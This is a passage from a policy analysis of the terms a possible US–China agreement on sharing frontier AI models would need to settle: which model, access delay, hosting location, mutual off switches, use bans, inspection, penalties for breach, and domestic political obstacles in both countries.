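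Closing the models would also hurt China. Governments that joined its new organisation to gain shared technology would ask why they were not getting what they had been promised. Chinese developers would lose many of the foreign users who adopted their models because they were free. Washington would lose too, because American and British officials can now download and test the leading Chinese models. If those models ran only in private data centres, each government would know less about the other's abilities and have more reason to assume the worst.

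Two-way controls might still make it easier for the two governments to agree on security standards for model weights, which would not require sharing a model. If both kept their strongest models closed, both would want to stop hackers and smaller states from getting them. Countries that now rely on Chinese open weights would be worse off, because they would lose access to China's strongest models.

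### What each would probably require

The table lists inferred terms for a deal in which the United States supplies a model to China. Neither government has published such terms.

| Question | Washington's likely demand | Beijing's likely demand | Could one deal satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | A version with strong safeguards, or an older one | The version that American agencies use | Only for ordinary civilian work |
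| How soon? | After American agencies have prepared their defences | The same day | No, but they could bargain over the delay |
| Where does it run? | In the United States | In China, preferably with the weights | No |
| Who can switch it off? | The US government, at once | Neither government alone | Only if each can also cut off something the other needs |
| What uses does the deal forbid? | Chinese military and intelligence work, hacking and distillation | The same uses for both countries | On biological weapons, probably; on military use, no |
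| Who inspects? | The supplier, by reading requests, and visitors to Chinese sites | Auditors with equal powers over both countries' companies, but no visits to sensitive sites | On tests before release, possibly |
| What follows a breach? | Immediate loss of access, and sanctions | A joint finding, with notice, before any penalty | No |

Chip policy is the best guide to which model Washington would offer China. The United States lets China buy its second-tier chip under licence and reserves the best ones for itself and friendly countries. The equivalent for models would be Fable, or an older version of Mythos. Access to Fable would address Beijing's complaint about exclusion but not its fear of an attack with Mythos.

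Delayed access is useful to China only if the delay is shorter than the time other models take to catch up. Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag, if Washington offered its general models four months late, Chinese users would already have had something as good for about a month. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months on cybersecurity, so a model that arrived four months late would still be two or three months ahead of them. Washington will therefore want the longest delay for cybersecurity models, the one kind that would still be valuable to China on arrival.

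Location is a harder problem, because no compromise gives either government what it wants. Trump wants American data centres in the United States, while Chinese authorities fear surveillance through American models. Putting the computers in a neutral country would give Beijing some protection against sudden seizure or tampering. But the chips and every new version of the model would still come from American companies, and Washington could pressure the host into stopping the service. The November restrictions on overseas data centres also suggest that Washington sees foreign locations as a loophole.

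The off switch might be negotiable if Beijing had one as well. China put export controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026. A deal could tie these supplies to model access, so that either government could answer a cutoff with one of its own. Russia's fuel deliveries to Ukraine in the 1990s worked this way while Ukraine still had warheads to hand over. The arrangement would weaken over time as American companies looked for other mines and Chinese factories and hospitals came to depend on the model. It would also put both rare earths and model access at risk in the same crisis.

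### Rules on use, inspection and punishment

A ban on military use would affect the two countries very differently, even though it sounds even-handed. If it covered only China, Beijing would be accepting a commercial product while its rival's armed forces used a stronger version against it. If it covered both, the American military would have to give up its own country's best technology in return for a Chinese promise. That promise would be hard to check because, although a supplier can read the requests it receives, a military engineer and a civilian one may ask the same question about a bridge or a battery.

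Narrower bans look more realistic. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The United States and China have both belonged to the treaty against such weapons since the 1980s, so neither would have to give up anything it openly seeks. A promise not to use a shared model against each other's hospitals or nuclear command systems would be more useful but harder to keep, because spies try to gain access to such systems long before anyone decides to attack.

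Beijing's own terms on inspection may help Washington. Equal disclosure and audit rules would apply to Moonshot and DeepSeek as well as to Anthropic and OpenAI, and American officials would like to know what Chinese companies have not released. Auditors could run the same agreed tests on both countries' models before release, which is close to what Bessent proposed to discuss. The two governments would probably not agree to more than that, because Washington would want to look for hidden models at military and intelligence sites, and Beijing would suspect the inspectors of identifying targets. The United States would be no more willing to open its own sites.

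The two governments would find it hardest to agree on punishment. A Chinese negotiator who remembered the June order against Anthropic would ask for written evidence, a notice period and a joint decision before any punishment. Washington would answer that a state caught using the model for an attack could do great damage during the notice period, and that a joint decision would give the offender a veto. Baruch and Gromyko had much the same argument in 1946.

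A graduated response could soften this dispute. After an accusation, the supplier might immediately suspend work on software flaws but keep medical and office uses running for sixty days while experts from both countries examined the evidence. This would work only for hosted access, because China would keep any weights it had already received. So American negotiators would resist handing over weights even if Beijing accepted every other term.

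The two governments' demands are easiest to reconcile for uses where the model is least important. Washington could tolerate Chinese companies using a safeguarded model on American computers for ordinary civilian work. Beijing could accept that with little danger as long as its critical systems ran on Chinese models. But such a deal would exclude the cybersecurity abilities that made Mythos worth asking for, and Chinese companies already have good substitutes for its other abilities.

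### Who could block a deal at home

An American president could license access to a model without asking Congress, but a successor could cancel the licence just as easily. A treaty would last longer but would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where suspicion of China is strong. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, has raised concerns that Beijing is secretly trying to turn Americans against AI. Congress could also forbid sharing by law, as it did with nuclear secrets in 1946.

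Trump has easier deals to pursue than one on AI. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said progress on farm trade was simpler than on AI or chips and could help Trump in agricultural states after Republican losses in the midterm elections (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent had spoken of differences between Treasury and Commerce over chips, though he played them down after Shenzhen. November was also a particularly bad month to propose giving China more technology, because Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned amid spying allegations, which China's foreign ministry called groundless.

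The companies own the models, and a licence permits them to serve China but does not require them to. Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies since 2025, citing national security. Its chief executive wants governments to verify one another's commitments and warn one another of danger, which is far less than sharing Claude with Beijing. Washington could offer to pay the companies or threaten to withhold government contracts, but it would have to explain to voters why it was pressing an American company to supply a rival. The Pentagon would probably object too, because its opponent would have a better model than before.

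Xi has fewer obstacles, because China's legislature does not block its leaders' decisions and Chinese companies have little power to refuse an order. But the armed forces and security services would be wary of foreign inspectors and of sending Chinese data to American computers. Developers such as Moonshot would object if a state-approved American model took their customers. Xi's promises are also less convincing abroad, because no Chinese court or legislature would stop him from breaking them.

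Much of the present cooperation depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, saw the working groups and military contacts agreed in September as an attempt to make the relationship more durable. Trump's term ends in January 2029. A Chinese planner deciding whether hospitals and factories should rely on an American model would have to consider what the next president might do, as the British learned when Roosevelt's promises did not outlast him.
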